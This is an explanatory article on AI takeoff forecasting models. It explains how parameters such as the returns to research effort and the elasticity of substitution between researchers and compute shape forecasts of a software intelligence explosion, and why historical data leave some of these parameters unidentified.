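# What to report when the inputs of an AI takeoff model do not fix its forecast

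## What goes into a takeoff model, and what comes out?

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period when AI progress accelerates because AI systems do a growing share of the research. A takeoff model is a small system of equations that describes this period. The user supplies numbers for inputs such as the current pace of progress, the growth of computing power and the difficulty of finding new ideas. A computer then solves the equations in small time steps, starting from the present, and returns a date, a duration or a rate of growth.

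Some modellers forecast the date of a milestone, such as the year in which AI can do all of a company's programming, while others forecast the time between two milestones. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, defines takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Tasks are weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary.

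A narrower question is whether better software alone could cause a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress, called a software intelligence explosion, while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) describes this as plausible. Software gets this attention because its feedback loop is short. A developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

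The first of these models was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" (2020), which used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the computing needed to train an AI as capable as a person. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) kept Cotra's distribution for that training requirement, allowed for larger spending and added the speed-up from AI doing research. The median year for AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks moved from 2053 to 2043. In March 2025 the research institute Epoch AI published *GATE* (2025), which links AI development to the whole economy. In that model, AI raises output, and part of the output funds more chips and research. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, published in April 2025, forecast a nearer milestone, the "superhuman coder", with 2027 among the most likely years. The same group, the AI Futures Project, published the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Three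 months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, presented a simplified descendant in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

### The law of motion

These models differ a great deal in size, but much of the work on software progress starts from one equation, which economists devised to describe innovation in a whole economy. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it for AI software as

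dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software quality. One can think of it as efficiency: if this year's algorithms reach last year's performance with a third of the computing, A has tripled. E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers after an adjustment for their skill and speed. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the amount by which software quality rises per unit of time. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to read:

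growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The parameter λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress per month. λ falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its pace.

The parameter β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of constant size improves its software by the same percentage every month. At β = 1, the same team adds the same absolute amount every month, so the percentage improvement halves each time the software's quality doubles. Some papers use φ, which equals 1−β, instead.

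The ratio r = λ/β, the "returns to research effort", combines the two. If research labour E grows by a steady percentage each year, software quality A can also grow steadily, provided that E^λ and A^β grow at the same rate. This happens when A grows r times as fast as E. Cumulative research input eventually grows by the same percentage as labour, so r is the number of doublings of software quality per doubling of cumulative research input. If r is 2, doubling the cumulative input quadruples software quality.

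As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, the researchers are copies of the software they are improving, so hiring no longer limits E. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of such a workforce. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens (short fragments of text) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million AI researchers, which Chan and colleagues say could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They also assume that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems.

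Now let a software advance halve the computing that each AI researcher needs. The same chips run 40 million of them. Labour has doubled because software quality has doubled, and in general

E = k·A

where k is a constant. This step is secure if A measures the efficiency of running AI systems. It is weaker if A measures the efficiency of training them, because better training yields more capable researchers, not more of them. E is then proportional to A only if a system trained with twice the effective computing is worth exactly twice as many researchers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues themselves call potentially questionable.

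Putting k·A in place of E in the law of motion gives

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

where c stands for k^λ. The whole behaviour of the basic model after full automation now hangs on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, so each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. If r equals 1, the doublings come at a constant pace. If r is below 1, AI systems still improve their successors, but each doubling takes longer and the acceleration fizzles out.

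A worked example shows how strong the effect can be. Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages over three fields of AI research, which puts r at about 1.39. The difference λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software improvements alone currently double the efficiency of training. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, since 1.31 multiplied by itself 8.5 times is roughly 10. Rounding up to nine doublings, they add up the series:

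4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

| Doubling of software quality | Length (months) | Time since full automation (months) | Pace at its end, as a multiple of the starting pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

At ten times today's speed, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. The later doublings add very little time, and the infinite series sums to about 19 months. Taken literally, the equation therefore yields infinite progress less than two years after full automation. Chan and colleagues note that this can't happen, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence, hardware can run only so fast, and r must eventually drop below 1 as progress nears physical limits. But the example is cautious in one respect, since it starts from today's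 doubling time and so leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers join the few thousand people now at the leading companies.

The ratio r = λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but the figure of 17 months also depends on the difference λ − β, which determines how quickly it accelerates. The example's values come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They warn that the available data cannot pin down the exponents λ and β individually, and they only hope that the ratio is more reliable. They also regard a λ above 1 as unrealistic, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r at 1.39 makes β 0.72 and shrinks the difference to 0.28, so the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

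### Chips as a bottleneck

The basic equation has one input, research labour. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, which requires a further parameter. A laboratory whose chips can run a hundred experiments a week will still run only a hundred if it hires ten times as many researchers and buys no new chips. Most of the researchers' ideas will wait in a queue, though choosing experiments better will help for a while.

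The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one research input replaces another. Above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Below 1, the scarcer input holds back the whole. Modellers usually build this in with a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) formula, which combines labour L and computing K into a single research input:

F = [a·L^ρ + (1−a)·K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

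The weight a sets how much labour counts relative to computing. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so F has a ceiling however much labour is added. In Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 (σ of about 0.83) is a speed-up in software progress by a factor of about 30, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers using today's chips. If the two inputs have equal weights, the ceiling is 2^5, or 32, times the starting level, which roughly matches that figure.

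When σ is below 1, an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion. Ho and Whitfill point out that if the stock of chips stays fixed, research input eventually depends on the chips rather than on the number of AI researchers, whatever the value of λ/β. Researchers dispute the values of both r and σ.

### From one run to a distribution

A larger model combines several such equations. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of Davidson's model is three CES formulas, one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. At each time step, the program computes the output of all three and uses it to set the capital, computing power and degree of automation for the next step. AI that automates more tasks raises output, which pays for larger training runs, which produce AI that automates even more tasks.

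The reasoning behind the result is still simple enough to do by hand. Davidson works with "effective compute", the physical computing in a training run multiplied by the quality of the software. He guesses that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Human investment alone would close about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap would take about eight years. In the full model, which has more bottlenecks, it takes about 12 years. Once AI does part of the research, the time falls to about five.

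Five years is the result of a single run with a best guess for every input. Davidson considers any gap between one and eight orders of magnitude plausible, and other inputs are uncertain too. Modellers use a Monte Carlo simulation to carry this uncertainty through to the result. They first assign each uncertain parameter an input distribution, which describes how probable they consider each possible value. The computer then draws one value at random from every distribution, runs the model with those values and records the answer. It repeats this thousands of times, and the recorded answers form the output distribution. Half of them lie below the median, and a tenth lie below the 10th percentile.

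A toy version needs only the basic equation. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as before, and five draws of λ − β are −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. With the first draw, progress never becomes ten times faster. With the others, it does so after about 60, 31, 17 and 10 months, respectively. The median is about 31 months, counting "never" as the longest time.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a simulation of this kind for the Full Takeoff Model, using 10,000 samples of the parameter values. The table lists the percentiles in Davidson's report alongside his own probabilities, which allow for factors the model leaves out, such as delays in training and deploying new systems.

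| Percentile | Takeoff in the simulation (years) | Davidson's own estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th (median) | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The simulation's figures cover only the runs in which AI can automate everything by 2100. The report gives medians of 2.9 years for takeoff and 2043 for full automation, while the website that documents the model gives 3.6 years and 2045.

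The median takeoff of about three years is well below the five years of the best-guess run because of how the inputs combine. A low training requirement rules out a large gap, because the requirement for the most capable AI sets an upper limit on the gap. Excluding the impossible pairs lowers the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Some draws also make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortens the median by roughly another year.

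The output percentiles follow from the input distributions and the equations, and they can be no better founded than what went in. A reader who sees only the percentiles may mistake them for a measurement, like the margin of error in a survey. Running a million draws instead of ten thousand reduces random noise in the percentiles, but it does not make a guessed input distribution any better founded. Davidson describes his guesses about the gap in effective compute as only "weakly informed by evidence from ML [machine learning] and biology". In December 2025 the team behind AI 2027 added a disclaimer that its forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there is not enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

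The toy simulation shows how such a judgment can change the forecast. Suppose a second modeller has the same data but thinks strong acceleration is less likely, and the five draws of λ − β are −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The equation is the same and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, but the median rises from 31 months to 60.

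## When does evidence leave a parameter open?

The two modellers in the toy simulation had the same data but disagreed about λ − β, and not necessarily because either was careless. Statisticians say that data identify a parameter when, given the model, only one value of the parameter could have produced the data. If more than one value could have, the data leave the parameter open, and the modeller has to choose a value on other grounds.

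The economist Charles Manski developed a theory for such cases, known as partial identification. If 80% of people answer a survey and half of those say yes, the share of yes among everyone lies between 40%, if all the nonrespondents would have said no, and 60%, if they would all have said yes. This range is called the identified set, the values that the data and the stated assumptions leave possible. Surveying ten times as many people won't narrow the range if a fifth of them still don't answer. Assuming that nonrespondents would have said yes as often as respondents narrows it to 50%, but the survey contains no evidence for that assumption.

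A parameter in a takeoff model can stay open for several reasons. It is structurally non-identifiable if many values would fit even perfect data of the available kind equally well. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* frames the test as whether continuous, noise-free observations would single out one value. The parameter is practically non-identifiable if such observations would single out one value but the actual data are too few or too noisy to do so. The equations themselves may also be in doubt, because several functional forms fit the record about equally well and the parameter means something different in each.

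To tell structural from practical failures, modellers in biology often draw a profile likelihood, a method that Andreas Raue and colleagues applied to this problem in 2009. The modeller fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time and plots the quality of the best fit. A sharp peak means that the data confine the parameter to a narrow range. If the line is completely flat, the other parameters can make up for any change in this one, and the failure is structural. A shallow curve points to a practical failure. *An in-silico analysis of experimental designs to study ventricular function* also classes a curve that is flat on only one side as a practical failure. According to *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model*, shallowness is a matter of degree, so the modeller has to choose a threshold.

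### Steady growth fixes only a ratio

The law of motion for software progress runs into the structural problem if the past was smooth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the law with an additional constant θ (theta), which sets the overall pace:

growth rate of A = θ · E^λ / A^β

Suppose that research input E and software quality A have both grown at constant rates, g_E and g_A. The left-hand side is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. Its numerator E^λ grows at the rate λ·g_E and its denominator A^β at the rate β·g_A. A fraction stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so

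β · g_A = λ · g_E, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

The historical record supplies g_A and g_E, which fix r but give no further information about λ or β. For any λ, the modeller can set β = λ/r, adjust θ to match the level of progress and reproduce the whole record exactly, so the profile likelihood of λ is flat.

A record of steady growth can't determine the exponents λ and β, because different pairs of values can produce it. Suppose research input doubles every year while software quality rises 2.61-fold. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2.64 each year, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2.64. With λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505, both factors are 1.62. In both cases the effects cancel and the growth rate stays constant.

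Full automation ends the cancellation, because the pace then depends on the difference λ − β. The second pair's difference is 0.195, half that of the first pair, which Chan and colleagues used. With the same first doubling of 4.5 months, each further doubling takes 2^(−0.195), or about 87%, as long as the last, instead of 76%. A tenfold pace now requires 17 doublings:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.8736^17) / (1 − 0.8736) ≈ 32 months

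Chan and colleagues calculated only the 17-month figure, which is for the first pair. The 32 months and the other new rows in the table come from putting different exponents into their calculation.

| λ | β | r | Doublings until progress is ten times faster | Months until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 11.9 | 23 |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 17.0 | 32 |
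| 0.35 | 0.253 | 1.39 | 34.1 | 62 |

All four rows fit the same history. If r stays at 1.39 after automation, progress accelerates in every row, but we can't infer from the history how fast. The table understates the disagreement because it gives every row the same first doubling. If automation suddenly multiplied research labour by a thousand, the law would multiply the pace of progress by 1000^λ, which is about 126 at λ = 0.70 and about 16,000 at λ = 1.40. The second number shouldn't be taken literally, but the gap shows how much the forecast depends on λ, which can't be estimated from steady growth.

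The identified set here is a straight line of (λ, β) pairs through the origin, which further assumptions can shorten. If λ is at most 1, a tenfold acceleration takes at least 23 months. There is still no upper limit, because the time grows without bound as λ approaches zero. Assuming that λ is also at least 0.5 gives a range of 23 to 44 months. Anyone who doubts this second assumption has reason to doubt the 44-month limit, but not the 23-month one.

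Data from another decade of steady growth would only make the estimate of r more precise. A sudden change in research input would be more useful. If a company doubled its research effort overnight, its pace of progress would jump by a factor of 2.64 if λ = 1.40, but 1.62 if λ = 0.70. Researchers could estimate λ from the size of the jump, and β from how quickly the jump faded as ideas became harder to find.

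### Long records with little information

Real records are never perfectly smooth, so in principle they contain some information about each exponent. They contain less when input and output move together more closely. As a rule of thumb, Erdil and colleagues calculate the effective number of observations for separating the exponents by multiplying the actual number by one minus the squared correlation between the logarithms of input and output.

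They apply this rule to a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared US productivity with the number of researchers for each year from 1948 to 2014. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 annual values are only about as informative as three would be if the series were uncorrelated. By the same rule, matching 67 years of uncorrelated data would take about 1,300 years of data this correlated.

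Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. A statistical test could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that research input has no effect. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ came out negative six times, which would mean that additional researchers slow progress. Leaving out those six cases, they put r at about 0.25 with a standard error of only 0.056. Bloom and colleagues did not estimate λ. They assumed it was 1, which gave them a β of about 3.1.

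Computer chess provides better data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 measurements of Stockfish's playing strength into software efficiency and used the number of tests completed per day as the research input. Testing grew unevenly enough to estimate the two exponents separately. The estimate of λ is 0.392 (standard error 0.079), and that of β is 0.476 (standard error 0.066). However, developers may run more tests when they expect progress, in which case the estimates mix the effect of testing on progress with the effect of expected progress on testing.

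Their result for r is also a reason to be cautious about the formula g_A / g_E. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the formula gives an r of 2.4, while the full fit gives 0.825. The formula is valid if both series grow at constant rates. Here the two estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold of 1, although the full fit has a standard error of 0.15 and so does not firmly exclude values above 1.

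AI research has nothing as detailed as the chess record. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses average growth rates for AI software quality and assumes that progress was constant, though it concedes that the evidence for this is quite weak. Progress may have sped up with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So even the ratio r, the only quantity that a steady record would fix, depends partly on the assumption that progress was steady.

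### When several equations fit

So far we have taken the law of motion as given. But modellers choose it too, and the data may not be enough to correct a poor choice.

Research involves luck, so a statistical version of the law needs a random term. The term can give each unit of research its own luck or give the same luck to all research done at the same moment. Erdil and colleagues report that this choice substantially affects the estimates of λ, β and r, and that theory does little to settle it. The modeller also has to decide what counts as research input. For a chess program, it could be the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrower group can grow much faster. Ideally, the modeller would keep whichever measure fits best, but Erdil and colleagues found that in many practical cases no measure fits significantly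 better than a model in which research input has no effect.

Other choices barely change how well a model fits the past but greatly change its forecast. The basic law has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so a huge increase in researchers produces a nearly instant leap in software. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation that combines research input and software quality in a CES formula with a negative ρ, so that the current level of software quality limits how much additional research can achieve. While research input is scarce, such an equation can behave much like the basic law. In the economies that the basic law originally described, researchers and productivity grow by only a few percent a year. The equations diverge when research input grows by several factors of ten in a few years, which is the case that a takeoff model has to describe. Ho and Whitfill,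 who discuss Trammell's equation, consider it more realistic about parallel work but harder to estimate.

Evidence can also leave open how easily labour substitutes for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two specifications to the same dataset and got opposite results.

A standard error measures how far an estimate might move under the chosen equation if chance had produced slightly different data, so it does not cover doubts about the equation itself. If the equation is wrong, the estimate can be far off and still have a small standard error. When data are so scarce that a modeller has only one growth rate per field, the modeller cannot test whether the equation fits.

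### Why the posterior repeats the prior

Bayesian statistics always produces a probability distribution, even when the data leave a parameter open. The modeller starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value is before seeing the data. The modeller then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which measures how well each value fits the data, to get the posterior. This shifts probability toward the values that fit better.

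Under steady growth, all pairs of λ and β with the same ratio fit equally well. The data can shift probability from one ratio to another, but they can't shift it between two pairs that share a ratio. In symbols,

p(λ | r, data) = p(λ | r)

Once r is known, the posterior for λ is just the prior for λ, restricted to the pairs that have this r.

Erdil and colleagues, for example, had a single figure for software progress in computer vision, a doubling every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They measured research input by counting the people who published papers in the field. For both exponents they used a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero, falls off slowly, and has half of its probability below 1. The posterior for β still has a median close to 1, but its 90% range is much narrower than the prior's, so the data seem to provide some information about β.

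Most of this narrowing comes from the ratio. One can check this by ignoring everything in the data except Erdil and colleagues' best estimate of r, 1.44, and working out what the two priors then imply. The middle row of the table gives the result, which is not in the paper. The other rows use the paper's figures.

| Computer vision | β: median (90% range) | λ: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1.00 (0.08 to 12.7) | 1.00 (0.08 to 12.7) |
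| Prior, restricted to r = 1.44 | 0.83 (0.19 to 3.7) | 1.20 (0.27 to 5.3) |
| Published posterior | 0.99 (0.22 to 4.1) | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.0) |

The restricted prior almost reproduces the posterior. The data did narrow r itself, whose 90% range shrank from between 0.027 and 37.5 to between 0.82 and 2.42. The prior still had some influence on r, because Erdil and colleagues had to choose a typical time scale for progress, a choice they describe as quite significant when there is only one data point to learn from.

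This matters for the 17-month figure because Ho and Whitfill estimated the exponents behind it with Erdil and colleagues' method, using priors they describe as "relatively uninformative". If these were the same half-Cauchy priors, a β of about 1 is roughly what the prior alone would suggest. Even with r fixed at 1.39, half-Cauchy priors on both exponents imply a wide range of forecasts, with a median of about 20 months until progress is ten times faster and a 90% range of 6 to 80 months.

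A modeller with firmer opinions would publish a much narrower range. Suppose one modeller believes that λ lies between 0.9 and 1.0, because researchers rarely get in each other's way, and another believes that it lies between 0.4 and 0.5, because they often do. If both accept r = 1.39, the first will forecast a tenfold acceleration in 23 to 25 months and the second in 44 to 54. These ranges don't overlap, yet both models fit the record equally well. The width of each range comes entirely from the modeller's opinion about λ, and more years of steady growth would not bring the two forecasts closer.

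### Do more parameters make a model worse?

Dropping a parameter from a takeoff model usually means fixing it at an unstated value, so a model with fewer parameters is not necessarily better. For example, a model that makes progress proportional to the number of researchers fixes λ at 1. For r = 1.39 it forecasts 23 months, without showing that forecasts of 32 or 62 months would fit the past just as well.

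Models with many open parameters can still forecast well. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, recall an earlier model of how cells respond to growth signals. Fitting all of its parameters together left the individual values very uncertain but produced well-constrained predictions. The behaviour of such models, which they call "sloppy", depends strongly on a few "stiff" combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the others. According to the review *Reverse engineering and identification in systems biology*, the group tested 17 systems biology models and concluded that all of them were sloppy.

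Hydrologists call a similar situation equifinality, a term Keith Beven brought into the field. A model that computes river flow from rainfall may have a dozen parameters for soils and slopes, and very different settings can reproduce the measured flow about equally well. Beven concluded that modellers should stop looking for the single best setting and work with all the acceptable ones.

Open parameters matter only if they change the forecast. If the forecast depends on the same combinations of parameters that shaped past growth, it will hardly change across the parameter values that fit the evidence. In the basic takeoff model, whether progress accelerates is such a forecast because it depends only on r. The time until progress is ten times as fast also depends on λ, which had no visible effect while growth was steady, so the evidence leaves that forecast open.

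A detail that a model can safely leave out under some conditions may matter under others. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, found that omitted details can become important when new experiments are chosen to complement the old ones. The model then fits badly, even if it described the earlier experiments well. Full automation of research would be a much larger change than a new experiment. A good fit to the years when people did the research is therefore weak evidence that the model includes everything important for the years after.

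It often helps to rewrite a model in terms of the combinations that the data do identify, as Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, does with ratios of observable growth rates. In the basic model, β can give way to λ/r, so that λ − β becomes λ(1 − 1/r). For r above 1, the time until progress is ten times faster is then

4.5 months × 0.9 / (1 − 2^(−λ(1 − 1/r)))

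The 0.9 is the sum's numerator for exactly a tenfold increase. This formula gives the same answers as the version with β, but it separates r, which has some historical evidence behind it, from λ, which steady growth leaves to judgment. In simulations, drawing λ and β independently from wide distributions will produce many pairs whose ratio contradicts the historical record. With the half-Cauchy priors, one draw in ten would have an r below 0.027 or above 37.5. Drawing r from its estimated distribution and λ from a separate one instead keeps every run consistent with past growth.

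However, rewriting cannot determine the value of λ. Modellers can drop λ from the calculation if they only want to know whether progress would accelerate. To forecast a date, they have to find another kind of evidence or state the value of λ they assumed.

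## Do the estimates of research returns and compute bottlenecks settle the question?

A record of steady growth does not determine λ, so it does not determine the speed of any acceleration. Whether a software intelligence explosion can happen at all depends on two other parameters, the returns to research effort r and the elasticity of substitution σ. Economists have estimated both, and the estimates fall on both sides of 1, the threshold for each.

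Davidson assumed a σ of about 0.83 when he estimated that unlimited AI labour would give a speed-up of at most about 30 times. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, he quotes Epoch AI's remark that there was "no good estimate of this key parameter". Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ.

### Reading σ from what companies buy

Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If extra computing can do part of a researcher's job, a company that wants to keep its costs down will respond by buying far more computing per researcher. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of computing, it will hardly change the mix. Whitfill and Wu turn this into an equation,

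ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where K is computing for research, H the number of researchers, w their wage and p the price of computing. If wages double relative to the price of computing, K/H grows by a factor of 2^σ. At σ = 2.58 that is a sixfold increase, and spending on computing triples relative to wages. At σ = 0.5, K/H rises by only 41%, so computing takes a smaller share of the budget than before.

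Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and compute prices from chip rental rates. Wages came from financial statements where available and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. Their baseline regression, which allows for permanent differences between the companies, gives a σ of 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 when they calculate it by simulation.

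The baseline treats a unit of computing as equally useful whatever the size of a company's models. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may have to test it at close to full size. In their other specification, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace K with the number of "frontier experiments" a company can run,

E = x · (research computing / training computing)

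where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. Computing became cheaper, but training runs grew even faster, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as one would expect if they couldn't replace experiments with people. This specification gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 by simulation). A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

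Whitfill and Wu also derive the conditions for an explosion once AI can replace human researchers but the stock of chips stays fixed. The table restates these conditions in terms of λ and β, where γ is the weight of computing in research.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β | r must be above 1 |
| σ exactly 1 | (1−γ) · λ > β | r must be above 1/(1−γ), which is 3 if γ is two-thirds |
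| σ below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas must get easier to find |

In the last case, the fixed chips cap research input, so the growth rate can keep rising only if each advance makes the next one easier. If that were so, a human team of constant size could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The outcome therefore depends on r if σ is 2.58, but if σ is near zero, an explosion is very unlikely whatever r is, unless AI systems also become better than people at extrapolating from small tests and so raise x.

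### Can the data choose between the two specifications?

The frontier specification fits the data better, explaining 98% of the variation against 86% for the baseline. However, Whitfill and Wu had no annual figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company in every year. They took this ratio from a report by the news site The Information on OpenAI's spending in 2024. The frontier specification therefore uses training computing to explain a quantity calculated from training computing, which accounts for some of the good fit.

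The assumption also sets E to x/3 for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their frontier estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

Changing the assumed ratio of experimental to training compute from 1:3 to 9:1 throughout would not change the estimate of σ, because it would add the same constant to every value of ln(K/H). A ratio that changed over the years could bias the estimate, and there is little reason to be confident that it stayed the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. This 9:1 ratio is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu used for the same company and year. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the newer estimate counts as experimental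 all training that did not directly shape a released model.

Whitfill and Wu offer one argument against their own baseline. If the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ, but σ falls from 2.58 to about zero. This evidence would be stronger if they had measured research compute separately, because any error in the assumed ratio can make training compute look important when it isn't.

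The baseline estimate is also less stable than its standard error suggests. It drops to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) if the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) when Whitfill and Wu adjust how they calculate computing prices. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an explosion at 0.89, or any value below 1, would require ideas to get easier to find. The frontier estimate ranges from −0.77 to 0.13 in their checks.

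A value of σ just below 1 rules out unlimited acceleration but still allows a large speed-up. With equal weights on labour and computing and λ = 1, the CES formula puts the ceiling at about 325 times the starting pace for σ = 0.89, 2 times for σ = 0.5 and 1.08 times for σ = 0.1. A forecaster who asks only whether σ exceeds 1 would miss the difference between a ceiling of 325 and one of 1.08. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If computing has two-thirds of the weight, the ceiling for σ = 0.89 falls from about 325 to 30.

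Neither specification has been tested under the conditions of a takeoff. In the data, computing became more abundant relative to researchers, whereas automation would multiply the researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed. The CES formula assumes that σ is the same in both directions and at any ratio of researchers to chips. That assumption can't be tested with data from a decade in which computing kept getting cheaper.

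Annual figures for how much compute each company uses for experiments and for final training runs would remove the need to assume a ratio. Records of how large the useful experiments were would help even more. The frontier specification would be the better description if those experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs, and the baseline would be better if small tests kept producing improvements that worked at full size. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many innovations they find. They also suggest testing whether algorithms developed in small runs still work in large ones, though few organisations could afford the largest runs.

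### Is r above 1?

If σ exceeds 1, the outcome depends on r. Erdil and colleagues' early estimate of r for computer chess, 0.825, was too imprecise to show whether r exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill later estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research input by counting the papers in each field and combined the count with a published rate of software progress.

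Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues report the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1. It appears to be the interval for language models, the only field whose interval Ho and Whitfill describe as exceeding 1.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of research input for language models, based on OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. If software progress was steady, r is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research input:

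r = g_A / (ε · g_K + (1−ε) · g_L)

Here g_K and g_L are the growth rates of computing and staff, and ε is the percentage by which research input rises when computing rises by 1%. They set ε to 0.67 because about two-thirds of the research budget goes to computing. The growth rates are continuous, so g_A = 1.1 means software efficiency triples each year. With g_K = 1.3 and g_L = 0.85, research input grows at about 1.15, and r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. This estimate, based on OpenAI's own inputs, is just below 1, whereas counting papers for the same field gives an r well above 1.

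The result is just as sensitive to the rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of this rate, for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and for the whole process of building a model. The table divides each estimate by the same 1.15. The last column shows the effective r if σ is exactly 1 and computing has two-thirds of the weight. Ho and Whitfill say every estimate of r should be cut to a third in that case.

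| What the estimate covers | Software efficiency multiplies each year by | r | r after the cut for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Pre-training, frontier models | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
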